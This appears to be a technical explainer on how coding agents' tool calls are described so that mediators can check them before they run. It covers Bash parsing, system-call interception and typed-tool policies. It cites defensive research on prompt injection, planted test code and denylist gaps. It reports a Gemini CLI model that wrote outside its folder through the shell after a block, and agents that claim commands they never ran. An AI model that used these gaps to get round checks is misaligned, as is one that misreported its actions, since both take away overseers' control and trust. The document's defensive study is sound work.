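# Describing AI agents' actions so that they can be checked before they run

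## Why a check on an agent's actions depends on how they are described

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, usually a tool's name and some arguments, the program that runs the agent carries it out, for example by editing a file, fetching a web page or running a command. The request is called a *tool call*, and the program is the agent's *harness*. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI work this way on developers' own machines. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

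A wrong tool call can delete files or send private data to a stranger, so many harnesses check calls before running them. A *mediator* receives each requested operation before it takes effect and applies a rule, the *policy*, to allow it, refuse it, or escalate it to a person or a slower check. Because the operation has not happened yet, the mediator cannot use its results. It has to rely on an *action description*, a record of what the operation will do, so its verdict can be no more reliable than that record.

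### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks an agent to throw away an old draft, and the variable `f` in the agent's shell session holds the file name "old report.txt". The model emits a call to the shell tool with one argument, the text `rm $f`. The standard Unix program `rm` deletes files, and `$f` stands for the variable's value.

The harness takes the command text out of the model's output and passes it to a *shell*, a program such as Bash that interprets command text and starts the programs it names. Bash replaces `$f` with its value and, because `$f` is not in quotation marks, splits the value at the space. The line now consists of the words `rm`, `old` and `report.txt`, so Bash starts `rm` with the last two words as its arguments. `rm` treats each argument as a file name and makes *system calls*, requests to the operating-system kernel, to delete "old" and "report.txt". The kernel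 deletes those files if they exist and leaves the draft, "old report.txt", on the disk.

Coding agents normally pass approved command text to a system shell, as all eight agents examined in Jieyu Li's *ParseGap* (2026) do. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) divides a command's path into five hops: the encoding of the tool call, the host's wrapper around the command, the shell's parse, the interface through which a new process receives its arguments, and the parser inside the program that runs. At each hop, one side writes the call as data and the other reads it, and the two can interpret the data differently.

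An *effect* of the request is a change or disclosure, such as a deleted file or a sent message. Every effect happens at the end of this path, while the mediator is usually near the beginning.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a component that checks every operation is much older than language models. Anderson (1972) proposed one in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. Controlling who can get to the computer does not stop such a user, so the defence has to operate where programs execute. Anderson's *reference monitor* compares every reference by any program to any other program, file or device with a list of the references that the program's user may make. One can picture the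 list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, and any programs that run without the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

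Anderson illustrated failure with a Honeywell machine of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a device, a program had to go through the operating system's supervisor, and the hardware suspended the confinement while most of the supervisor ran, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not qualify as a reference monitor, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

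In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into a general design principle, *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also warned against saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have been withdrawn since. Coding agents are prone to this mistake because, as Li and colleagues note, a permission the user grants once keeps applying to later actions.

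Two other principles from the same paper apply to mediators. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a mechanism refuses access unless there is a reason to grant it. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to block something legitimate, so users complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Unnoticed errors are also the reason for *economy of mechanism*, the principle that a design should be small and simple, because normal use rarely exercises the improper paths and people have to find errors by reading the code.

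Li and colleagues apply Anderson's requirements to present agents. Rules written into the model's instructions ("stay in this directory") meet none of them. The model may not follow the rules, hostile text in the same input can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the file outside the folder through the shell tool, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Even one such run shows that the product did not check every path to the file.

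In Anderson's setting, a request already names a program, a file, and whether to read or write, which is what the table needs. A mediator in front of an agent's shell receives a line of text in a programming language, and somebody has to translate that line into something the policy can look up.

### What a description must preserve

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Write *x* for an operation, *d(x)* for the description that the mediator records, and *v(x)* for the verdict the operation deserves in view of everything it will actually do. A policy is a function *p* from descriptions to verdicts, and the mediator is right about *x* when *p(d(x)) = v(x)*. Some policy can be right about every operation exactly when the following holds for all operations *x* and *y*:

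*if d(x) = d(y), then v(x) = v(y).*

The condition is necessary because a function returns one output for one input. If two operations share a description, and one deserves "allow" while the other deserves "refuse", then the policy gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. The condition is also sufficient. When it holds, let *p* assign to each description the verdict that all operations with that description deserve, and *p* makes no mistakes. (This proves that a correct policy exists. Somebody still has to write it.)

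The proof shows that when two operations share a description but only one should be allowed, no refinement of the rules can separate them. The policy's author can only choose between an *over-allow*, which lets a forbidden effect happen, and a *false positive*, which stops permitted work. Escalating to a person does not necessarily help, because someone who sees only the description *d(x)* in the approval prompt cannot tell the operations apart either.

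Recording the full command text would not solve the mediator's problem, because the text alone does not determine what a command does. Jieyu Li defines a command's effects as a function of both its text and the state in which it runs: the project folder, the files outside it and the inherited environment variables. For example, `rm $f` can delete a scratch file in one session and a year's accounts in another, depending on the value of `f`.

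Recording the text together with the entire state would trivially satisfy the condition, but the policy's rules would then have to encode how Bash and `rm` act on that text and state. A useful description keeps only the differences that affect the policy's decision, and these vary by policy. A rule that only forbids network traffic can treat all deletions alike, while a rule that protects particular files requires their exact names. A description is *faithful* when it matches what will be executed in every respect that affects the policy's decision.

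A description can fall short of this by being false. Suppose a mediator looks up the variable in the earlier command, `rm $f`, finds "old report.txt", and records "delete one file, old report.txt". That description would be correct if the command were `rm "$f"`, but without the quotation marks the shell splits the name at the space and tries to delete two files, "old" and "report.txt". A policy that permits the deletion of old drafts and protects "report.txt" will allow the command, and the protected file will be deleted. The error is in the description, not the policy.

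A description can also be true and leave out what matters. The Unix command `find . -name '*.log'` lists the log files under the current folder, and adding `-delete` to the end deletes them. "Runs find in the current folder" is a true description of both commands. A mediator that records only the program's name must either allow both commands or block both. Jieyu Li found a similar mistake in Codex CLI, whose stock danger classifier looked for `rm` only in its forced form and rated a deletion through `find` as safe.

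Both failures are collisions in the notation, but they need different repairs. Extra detail does not correct a false description if the mediator derives that detail from the same misreading. A perfect reading of the shell's grammar does not fix an omission, because Bash treats `-delete` as an ordinary word and only `find` gives it a meaning. An early version of Jieyu Li's mediator had no rules about the arguments of individual programs, and it allowed 32 of 55 test commands in which an approved inspection program writes a file or starts another program.

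Similar omissions occur elsewhere in computer security. In *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) studied 75 publicly reported incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which an item passed a correctly working check but lacked a property that the receiving system relied on. In the SolarWinds attack, customers' machines verified a valid signature on an update. The signature established who had signed the software, but not that the build process had produced it from the intended source code. Kim and colleagues excluded six candidate incidents because the check was absent or broken, so their count cannot be used to estimate what share of all breaches has this form. The incidents they studied occurred in operating systems, cloud services and network equipment.

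### Accidents, injected instructions and dishonest tools

The unquoted `$f` is an accident. The model wrote a poor command, and Bash executed it according to its rules. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* calls this a generation error and reserves *divergence* for calls whose meaning changes after the model writes them, for instance when a receiving program reinterprets characters that it should have taken literally. A divergence is loud if the agent gets back an error flag or an error message about parsing or quoting, and silent otherwise. After a silent divergence, the agent carries on as though the call had worked. A loud divergence also does damage, because the agent reads an error about its own text and may rewrite a call that was correct. A mediator needs a faithful description of the action whether the model wrote the call wrongly or its meaning changed afterwards.

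In *prompt injection*, an adversary hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails, web pages and project files. Dongol (2026) explains in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that the model may follow these instructions as if the user had given them. Li and colleagues identify this as an old problem, the *confused deputy*, in which an outsider induces a program to use the authority the user gave it.

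Two operations that collide once in a million commands cause the mediator little trouble if accidents are the only threat, but an attacker who knows of the collision can try to steer the agent to it every time. The attacker may also control part of the state. In Jieyu Li's threat model, the adversary controls the untrusted text that the agent reads and the files, links and scripts inside the project folder, so a faithful description can become false after someone changes a file.

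A tool that does more than its documentation says poses a separate difficulty. The mediator may interpret the call exactly as documented and still describe the action falsely, because the documentation is false. Analyzing the request alone can't reveal this. Many designs don't address this problem. Jieyu Li trusts the system programs outside the project folder, and Dongol leaves deceptive tool descriptions out of scope.

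### What mediation leaves alone

A mediator limits what an agent can do but does not correct what the model is trying to do. An agent with permission to edit a source file can fill it with bad code, and a policy about file locations will allow the edit because it is accurately described as "writes to this file". A mediator also may not detect that an injection has happened. In Dongol's example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email containing only the instruction "send your calendar" gets the same calendar sent. Alice did not authorise this, since the email was not a meeting request, but Dongol's criterion accepts the disclosure because the attacker learns only what a genuine request would have revealed.

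Some agent misbehaviour never reaches the mediator. Li and colleagues mention agents that claim to have run a command when they have not, in which case there is no request to check. Anderson described similar limits to the original concept, which assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that somebody guards the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

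A mediator must also let the agent do its work as well as block harm. Dongol observes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so anyone evaluating a mediator must separately measure whether the agent can still finish its tasks.

### How often the checks fail

Defects in these checks are common. Jieyu Li found 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 that report a way around the approval of shell commands, after removing duplicates by their identifiers. That is between ten and eleven a month. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw. The other 58 are spread over ten other agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot.

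An advisory records a defect that somebody found and published, and it does not imply that anyone was attacked. A product can collect many advisories because many people examine it or because its maintainers publish readily, so OpenClaw's two-thirds share is weak evidence that it is worse built than the rest. A low count would not show that a product is sound, either. Jieyu Li's direct tests of eight agents are better evidence that the weakness is general, because every checker allowed some commands whose effects the test policy prohibited.

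## Choosing where to intercept and what to record

A mediator can intercept a request at several points between the model's output and the effect, and each point provides different information for describing the action. The main options are the declared tool call, the shell command, the system call and the host's input/output boundary, where data enter or leave the machine or container the agent works in, for example at a proxy that carries all its network traffic.

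### One test run at four points

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a web shop's order form. After editing the code, the agent calls a tool named `run_tests` with the argument `tests/orders`. The tool starts the shell command `python -m pytest tests/orders`, which uses pytest, a common program for running Python tests. In this harmless run, the tests write some temporary files, and one test downloads a table of exchange rates.

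A mediator at the tool call receives the tool's name, its argument and, if the harness passes it on, the model's stated purpose for running the tests. It receives no information about the temporary files or the download, because neither is in the request.

A shell command shows which program will start and with which arguments, but when it runs Python tests, what Python does depends on the test files. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) includes this among the ways to attack an agent. An attacker can plant harmful code in a project's tests and wait for an agent to run them as part of its ordinary work, and the command text is the same with or without the planted code.

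Their mediator, AgentBouncer, works on system calls instead. At that level the test run becomes a long list, since even `ls`, which only lists files, makes many system calls. The list includes Python starting, library and test files being opened for reading, a file under `/tmp/pytest-of-ana` being opened for writing, and a connection to a numeric address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Each local effect appears before the kernel carries it out, whichever program made the call.

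The list doesn't include the reason for any entry. Joos and Pradel use the example of adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that Bash runs when it starts. An agent needs to make this change if it has to add a folder to the shell's search path, but if it is updating a README file, the change is unnecessary and could serve an attacker. The system call is the same in both cases, so a policy based only on system calls can't distinguish them. AgentBouncer's judge, a language model, therefore receives the user's task and the tool call along with each system call.

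Encryption also hides what a connection is used for. Joos and Pradel note that installing a package from a public registry and sending data to an attacker's server both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. AgentBouncer forces outgoing traffic through a proxy, which decrypts web requests and recovers the method (GET to fetch something, POST to send something), the URL and the body. For raw connections that are not web requests, it gets only the destination's host and port.

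| Point of interception | What the mediator sees of the test run | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Declared tool call | `run_tests` on `tests/orders`, with the model's stated reason | The program that starts, the temporary files, the download |
| Shell command | Python will run pytest on `tests/orders` | What the test code does, and why the agent wants it run |
| System call | Python starts, files open for reading, a temporary file opens for writing, a connection goes to an address on port 443 | The reason for each operation, and the URL and data inside the encrypted connection |
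| Input/output boundary, with decryption | A GET request for the exchange rates, and the reply | Everything that stays on the machine, including the temporary files |

The four points also differ in which actions can bypass them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that modifies the client libraries of 14 agent frameworks while they run, so that each tool call waits for a verdict. The system does not check calls that the program makes outside those libraries. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of tool-call rules that can run as a separate proxy or as a library inside the agent. The proxy is easier to install, but it misses tools built into the agent.

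A mediator that intercepts system calls covers every program on the machine but misses what happens elsewhere. If a tool asks a hosted customer database to delete a record, the deletion happens on another company's computer, and the local kernel sends only encrypted bytes. The best available description of the action is the tool call or the decrypted request. System-call mediation therefore matters more for a coding agent, whose effects are mostly local, than for an agent that works through business services.

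### The fields of a record

The table lists eight fields that an action description may need, who can supply each, and how far a mediator can rely on it.

| Field | Supplier | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The model names a tool or program, and the mediator maps the name to an operation | As good as the mapping |
| Resource | The model gives a name, and the mediator resolves it to a file, record or URL | Good after resolution, until someone changes what the name refers to |
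| Access mode | The mediator, from the system call, or the tool's author, from a declaration | Good from the system call; from an author, as good as the author |
| Arguments | The model | An exact record of the request, but no evidence that the user wanted it |
| Working directory | The mediator, from the process that will run the command | Good if the mediator reads it just before execution |
| Environment | The mediator, from the same process | Good as a record, though an attacker may have influenced the values |
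| Origin of the data | The harness, which labels each input as it arrives | As complete as the labelling |
| Reversibility | The tool's author, or the mediator after looking for a copy | Often depends on the state at that moment |

An operation is hard to judge without knowing which resource it acts on. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) wrote a map of what the AI components of a trading application may do. The first draft of the map forbade the function that writes data files, to stop the AI from changing settings. Four of the application's five entry points then failed the check, because the AI writes its own log through the same function. Takashita had to distinguish writes to the account ledger from writes to the log before the map was usable.

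Names are also weak evidence of which operations a program performs. The application already had a test that searched one source file for forbidden names. One of those names, `place_order`, appeared nowhere in the code, and the functions that placed and sold orders were missing from the list. Takashita planted eight violations in a copy of the program. The name search caught two of them, and a check that traced which functions each entry point could reach caught all eight. The same person wrote the check and planted the violations, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the check would catch violations nobody thought of. The name search's six misses are more informative because they include simple changes, such as calling the function under another name.

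Aegis gives the content of a call's arguments priority over the tool's name, which makes it harder to disguise a dangerous call by relabelling it. It collects all text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and checks it against 22 patterns for signs such as hostile database queries and the names of sensitive files. If the arguments exceed its limits, it treats the call as suspicious. Yuan and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they compiled from known techniques, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which matched one of the attack patterns. Because that pattern matches the form of the text, an ordinary query and a hostile one can get the same description.

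A mediator that understands a particular service's requests can record more than the shape of the text. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, place a mediator between the agent and a remote service and give it a context with five parts:

*κ = (A, a, o, x, h)*

Here *A* is the agent, *a* the action, *o* the resource, *x* the complete arguments and *h* trusted information from outside the call. For a request to list tasks in the software work tracker Jira, *a* is "list", *o* is the collection of tasks, and *x* holds the search filter and the maximum number of results.

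The agent writes the arguments but does not control the other parts. The platform attaches the agent's identity separately, because an agent that could choose its own identity could also choose a more permissive policy. A *connector*, which somebody has to write for each service, translates the request into an action and a resource. If the connector leaves out an action or a field, the policy doesn't cover it.

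This mediator can refuse a call, hold it for outside approval or narrow it, and it can remove parts of the reply before the model receives them. Millstone and colleagues tested it in 3,621 trials with four models, using simulated versions of Jira and of ServiceNow, a similar business service. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% for agents that had only written rules in their instructions and 0.2% for agents that also had the mediator. Weighting each group of related scenarios equally gives a reduction of 41.2 percentage points.

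The protected agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, compared with 79.1% for the unprotected agents, but the share of trials with a result both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points in the weighted comparison. In four trials, the model reconstructed an exact protected value from other information and included it in the answer, even though it had never received that value. The connectors covered two simulated services that the experimenters had set up, so the results don't show how well such mappings would work on a live service that changes over time.

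The record should include the working directory and the environment because, as with `rm $f`, the command text alone does not determine what will happen. In the web-shop example, `tests/orders` refers to a different folder if an earlier command has moved the session to another project, and the tests may read their database's address from an environment variable that does not appear in the command. The working directory the model reports may be out of date, so the mediator should read both fields from the process that will run the command.

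The harness is a better source than the model for where data came from. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest and that an attacker may have written anything a tool returns. Text that can steer the model's actions can also steer what the model reports about its sources. The harness can label each input on arrival with the file or web page it came from. Keeping the labels accurate is harder afterwards, because the model may combine everything it has read into one new tool argument. With these labels, a policy can make permission depend on where data came from.

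Reversibility has the least support in existing systems. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, observe that no operating-system abstraction classifies operations as reversible, compensable or irreversible. A compensable operation is one that a later action can make up for, as a refund makes up for a payment. A fixed label per tool works for sending email, which nobody can undo, but not for overwriting a file, which is reversible only if a copy exists, for example in version control. The tool's author cannot know whether one will exist, so the mediator has to look for a copy or make one.

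### Rules over typed arguments

Progent builds its descriptions from the tool call's own structure. A tool definition gives the tool's name *t* and a list of parameters, each with a type: number, text, true-or-false value or array. A call supplies a value for each parameter. A rule then has the form

*E t* when { *e₁, …, eₘ* }, fallback *f*

where *E* is "allow" or "forbid", each *e* is a condition on the arguments, and *f* says what to do about a blocked call. The conditions can compare values, look for a value in a list, measure an array's length, match text against a pattern, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the agent.

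In the running example of Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails in the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the user's name is `alice`. The rule for that message can be written out as follows:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" },
fallback return "Recipient not allowed"
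```

For a message to `bob`, Progent replaces `to` with `bob`, which makes the condition false. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and a rule matches when all its conditions are satisfied. Progent lets a call through if no "forbid" rule for the tool matches and at least one "allow" rule does, and blocks it otherwise. In the example, one of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent still finishes the summary.

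The Slack rule has no condition on the message's text, so all messages to `alice` are equivalent under this policy. This is reasonable when the recipient is the user, but it would not be if the message went to a public channel.

Writing such rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes revisions as tool results come in. An injected instruction in those results could lead it to propose a harmful rule. Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A revision *P′* takes effect automatically only when

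*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true together, searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If it finds one, the revision needs approval. Limiting Slack messages to `alice` passes this test. Adding `send_email` fails it, even if the same revision withdraws another permission. The solver can do this because the rules are conditions on typed values. It could not compare two policies that somebody had written in ordinary English.

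Shi and colleagues tested Progent using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests simulated a careless user who approves every proposed expansion of the policy. The initial policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each proposed expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of revisions needed approval. Agents completed about as many harmless tasks as they did without Progent.

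Most of the remaining failures on ASB came from attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools. A rule is only as accurate as the tool definitions it refers to. The results also provide little evidence about agents that use a shell, because AgentDojo's tools have separate parameters for things such as a recipient, whereas a shell tool typically has one text parameter for the whole command. In Progent's grammar, a condition on that parameter can only test the text. Progent also does not block attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading the agent to prefer one product among several acceptable ones.

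### Triples for system calls

AgentBouncer turns each system call into an *access request*, the triple (operation, resource, access mode). The test run from the web-shop example would include triples like these, with a dash where no access mode applies:

```
(execute, /usr/bin/python, -)
(open, /tmp/pytest-of-ana/pytest-0/order.json, write)
(GET, https://rates.example/latest, -)
```

The operation belongs to one of four families: files, program execution, network, and process management. The resource is what the operation acts on. Some operations have more than one resource. Copying, for example, has a source and a destination. The access mode applies only to files. The proxy puts web requests into the same form, with the method as the operation and the URL as the resource, and adds the request's body.

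The format deliberately discards detail. Linux has many flags for opening a file, and AgentBouncer reduces them to "read" and "write". Its stored rules for files are even less detailed. They name only the access mode, so one rule covers every file operation with that mode on a resource and everything below it. For example, a rule that allows writing to a script also allows making the script executable. Joos and Pradel argue that this adds little risk, because anyone who can write to a file can already replace its contents, and running the file remains a separate request.

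The loss is greater for deletion. AgentBouncer treats creating and deleting files as writes, so a stored rule that lets tests create files in a folder also lets them delete the files already there. This is harmless in a temporary folder, but a policy for a folder of accounts might well need to allow new files and protect old ones. A rule that names only the access mode cannot express that difference, but the full triple can, because its operation field distinguishes opening a file from removing it.

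One translation into triples works for every program on the machine, since they all use the same kernel, whereas Progent's typed calls need a definition for each tool. But Progent's rules can refer to a recipient or a payment amount, which the kernel handles only as bytes.

### What a tool's author declares

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems. A program called a *server* offers tools, and a *client* in the harness requests a list of them. In the specification's example (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the list contains a tool called `get_weather`, with a short description and an *input schema*, which formally specifies the arguments' names and types. Its one argument, `location`, is text giving a city name or zip code.

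A mediator can use the schema to reject malformed calls and to write rules like Progent's. The example schema omits which company receives the location and whether the server keeps it. Schemas for replies are much rarer. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, about one in eight, declared an output schema, so a mediator that filters replies usually has to get their structure from elsewhere.

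The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions, which had kept information between calls. A server that needs to keep information now issues a handle, a short identifier that later calls pass back as an ordinary argument. Handles for an empty draft and a signed contract could look alike, so a mediator needs a way to find out what a handle refers to.

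Tool authors can also attach *annotations*, four true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing. `destructiveHint` means its changes may be destructive rather than only additive. `idempotentHint` means repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside parties. Without annotations, a client should assume the worst on all four points. Many servers omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

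The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in March 2026 that annotations carry no guarantee of accuracy, and that clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The maintainers were describing the November 2025 revision, which the July revision has since replaced. When the annotations were proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust.

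A mediator can let any server's hints make a check stricter, but let only a trusted server's hints relax one. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the client can add a confirmation step, and the user loses only a little time if the hint is false. But if the server falsely marks the tool as read-only and the client skips a confirmation as a result, the user could lose their files.

Even when the mediator trusts annotations, they have another limit, because they describe a tool and the mediator has to judge individual calls. A database tool that accepts any query has to be marked as potentially destructive, so the mediator can't tell from the hint whether a particular query deletes data. A shell tool has the same problem on a larger scale. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a draft proposal for preflight checks, and the group behind the list is considering annotations that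 change from one call to the next.

Agent systems do not yet share a common vocabulary, and these proposals are part of the search for one. Steinder and Franke find no consensus in 2026 on the core abstractions, and note that one framework's tools cannot audit an authorization policy written for another. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool annotations counts six independent proposals without a coherent overall view. Its participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, but the group belongs to one protocol and is not a formal standards body like ISO. It also covers less than a full action description, since a tool's annotations do not include the working directory, the environment or the source of an argument.

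### Removing tools by name

One simple policy for a harness with many named tools is to remove those that can cause a forbidden effect. Takashita examined how much this achieves when one of the remaining tools is a shell. A commercial coding agent listed all 143 tools that its harness offered in one session and assigned each to one or more of ten classes of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a person. The agent could see 43 of the tools at the start and had to run a search to load the other 100. Those 43 already covered all ten classes.

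For each class of effect, Takashita then removed every tool listed as having that effect, except the shell, and asked whether the agent could still produce it. The agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets from the environment. Removing the tools blocked the other five effects (changing an external service, publishing, contacting a person, starting another agent and scheduling a later action) only because they need credentials that the shell did not have.

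The result for secrets is not very informative because the shell was the only tool listed for that class, so there was nothing else to remove. The other four cases show the difficulty for the policy, since the harness had dedicated tools for those effects and removing them changed nothing. When Takashita removed only the shell, the agent lost only the ability to read secrets.

The evidence is thin. It covers one session of one product, and the agent itself did the classification from the tools' descriptions. Nobody checked its answers by carrying out the effects. The inventory also leaves out the harness's permission prompts for some individual calls. But the central finding hardly depends on these details, because a general shell can write files and start programs by design. The finding also agrees with what Li and colleagues saw in Gemini CLI.

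### Narrow tools or a general shell

Narrow tools make the mediator's job manageable. A call to `send_slack_msg` has a field for the recipient, so the mediator can apply a rule about recipients without interpreting free text, and a solver can check whether a new policy is stricter than the old one. However, someone has to write and maintain the tools and their connectors, and the agent cannot do anything that no tool covers.

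A shell removes that limit by giving the agent compilers, package managers, version control and every other program on the machine through one interface, so nobody has to anticipate which combinations it will need. In their tests, Joos and Pradel used mini-swe-agent, which can run arbitrary shell commands and performs strongly on a benchmark of real software issues. They argue that programming tasks are too varied for fixed rules, which block legitimate work or miss attacks.

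A tool that accepts only a narrow set of parameters can still have a wide range of effects. `run_tests` accepts only a folder name, but it executes whatever code the folder contains, which the agent may have just written. The tool can therefore do nearly everything a shell can, though it looks easy to describe. To limit its effects, its author would have to confine the test process as well as restrict the arguments.

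Users disagree about which drawback they would rather accept. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts a nuisance and prefer to rely on sandboxes, which use the operating system to restrict what a process can reach. Companies that deploy agents want richer annotations than the protocol has.

A system can combine typed tools and a shell, using each for the work it suits. Takashita's inventory suggests making messages, publishing and business services available only through typed tools, and keeping their credentials out of the shell. The agent can then use a sandboxed shell to work on the project's own files. The mediator reads the recipients and records directly from the typed calls, and for the shell it relies on system calls or on a translation of the command into typed steps. This arrangement fails if the shell can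 obtain the service credentials. In the session Takashita examined, the shell could read secrets from the environment, so anyone adopting this arrangement has to make sure those secrets don't include the service credentials.

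## Translating a shell command into a description

To describe a shell command faithfully, a mediator has to predict which programs Bash will start, with which arguments, and which files will change. Its builder first has to know how Bash processes text.

### What Bash does with a line

Suppose the agent working on the web shop gathers the unfinished items from the project's text files into one list:

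```
cd "$SHOP" && grep -h TODO *.txt > "lists/$USER.md"
```

The program `grep` prints the lines that contain a given word, and `-h` makes it leave out the file names. In this session `SHOP` holds `/home/ana/shop` and `USER` holds `ana`.

| What Bash does | Result in the example | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the text into commands and words | Two commands, `cd` and `grep`. The `&&` between them means that `grep` runs only if `cd` succeeds | The text |
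| Replaces variables with their values | `/home/ana/shop` and `lists/ana.md` | The session's variables |
| Replaces file patterns with matching names | `*.txt` becomes `ideas.txt orders.txt` | The current folder and the files in it at that moment |
| Removes the quotation marks | The folder name and the output file's name lose their marks | The text |
| Opens redirections | The `>` makes Bash create `lists/ana.md`, or empty it if it exists | The text, the variables, and any links in the file system |
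| Starts the program | `/usr/bin/grep` with the arguments `-h`, `TODO`, `ideas.txt` and `orders.txt` | The folders that Bash searches for programs, and their contents |

Bash finishes `cd` before it expands anything in the `grep` command, so `*.txt` matches files in the shop's folder. A mediator that expanded the pattern in the folder where the session started would record the wrong files. Bash also opens the output file before it starts `grep`, so it empties an existing list even if `grep` finds nothing.

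A correct parser can divide the text and remove the quotation marks without any information about the machine. The other steps depend on the machine's state, so a mediator can do them in advance only if it reads the same state that Bash will use. Reading that state isn't enough for *command substitution*, in which Bash runs a command nested inside the line and inserts its output into the text. The mediator would have to run the nested command to get its output, and that command might do harm.

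This dependence on state is common in ordinary commands. Jieyu Li collected 184 apparently read-only commands, and 20 of them were fragments of longer scripts, with variables that only the rest of the script would set. File patterns also depend on state. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, put 50 deliberate faults into a mediator, one at a time, and counted how many the tests caught. Deleting one file from the test folder changed the count from 46 to 47, because one result depended on which files a pattern matched.

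### A cleanup command with an unset variable

After the tests, the agent wants to delete the shop's temporary files:

```
rm -r "$SHOP/tmp"
```

The `-r` makes `rm` delete a folder and everything in it. With `SHOP` set as before, the folder is `/home/ana/shop/tmp`. But a harness may start a new shell for each tool call, so a variable that the agent set in an earlier call no longer exists. By default, Bash treats an unset variable as empty text. The path then becomes `/tmp`, the folder that programs on the machine share for temporary files, and `rm` deletes whatever the user has permission to delete there. The quotation marks don't prevent this, because they only stop Bash from splitting the value.

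A mediator that assumes the variable has its usual value will describe this command falsely. If it reads the variable from the process that will run the command, it will record `/tmp`. (Bash also has a setting that turns the use of an unset variable into an error, which would stop this particular accident.)

Reading a variable's value from the process is not enough if the same line changes the variable first. For instance, one command might read a folder name from a file into `SHOP`, and the next might delete that folder. Jing's mediator splits such a line into commands and judges each one separately, without carrying variables from one to the next. Jing lists carrying variables between commands among the things the design cannot do at all.

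### Lists of forbidden commands

Some harnesses avoid most of this interpretation by comparing the command with lists of patterns. In the usual arrangement, described in *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), the harness always refuses commands on a *denylist*, always runs commands on an *allowlist*, and sends everything else to the user or a language model for a decision.

A denylist identifies commands by their text, so it can miss commands that have the effect its writer wants to prevent. In Chen and Lin's running example, a project's denylist blocks six common text-printing programs from reading files that hold passwords and similar settings. The list omits other standard programs that can print the same files, often as a side effect of another job such as comparing or copying.

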